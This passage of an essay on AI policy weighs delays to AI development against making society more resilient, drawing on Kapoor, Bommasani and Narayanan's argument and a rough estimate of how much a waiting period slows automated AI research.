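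Some critics ask why companies that believe AI is dangerous do not slow down (*America needs responsible leadership on AI development. It has Trump instead*, The Korea Times, 2026). Anthropic's delay shows that they can, at least for a few weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rule that applied to all of them would allow a longer delay without changing their ranking, but it would still leave competition from China.

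### Adapting instead of slowing down

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for putting more effort into preparing society for AI. They accept that AI will transform society and that models will keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend mainly on how fast people and organisations can change. A hospital with a better diagnostic model, for example, still has to test it, train its doctors and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They therefore recommend reforming institutions and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks.

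Resilience has the great advantage of not requiring a rival's agreement. Better computer security protects a company whether the attacker is an American model, a Chinese model or a human hacker. Hugging Face detected and contained the July break-in by itself, several days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

A common argument for slowing AI development is that it would give society time to adapt. Altman has said that companies may have to pace development so that society can "harden" against new abilities. An AI company can also use a new model in its own research within days, long before hospitals or governments have adapted to the previous one. If recursive self-improvement is possible, slow adoption elsewhere would not slow it down.

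Kapoor and colleagues take automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They see a widening gap between how well models do on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Research includes a lot of open-ended work, such as deciding which ideas are worth testing, and AI models have so far been poor at inventing new training methods without help. If that continues, each new model will speed up research only a little, so a waiting period will delay progress only a little. Even a 90-day wait would delay progress by about two weeks if the model made researchers 20% faster.
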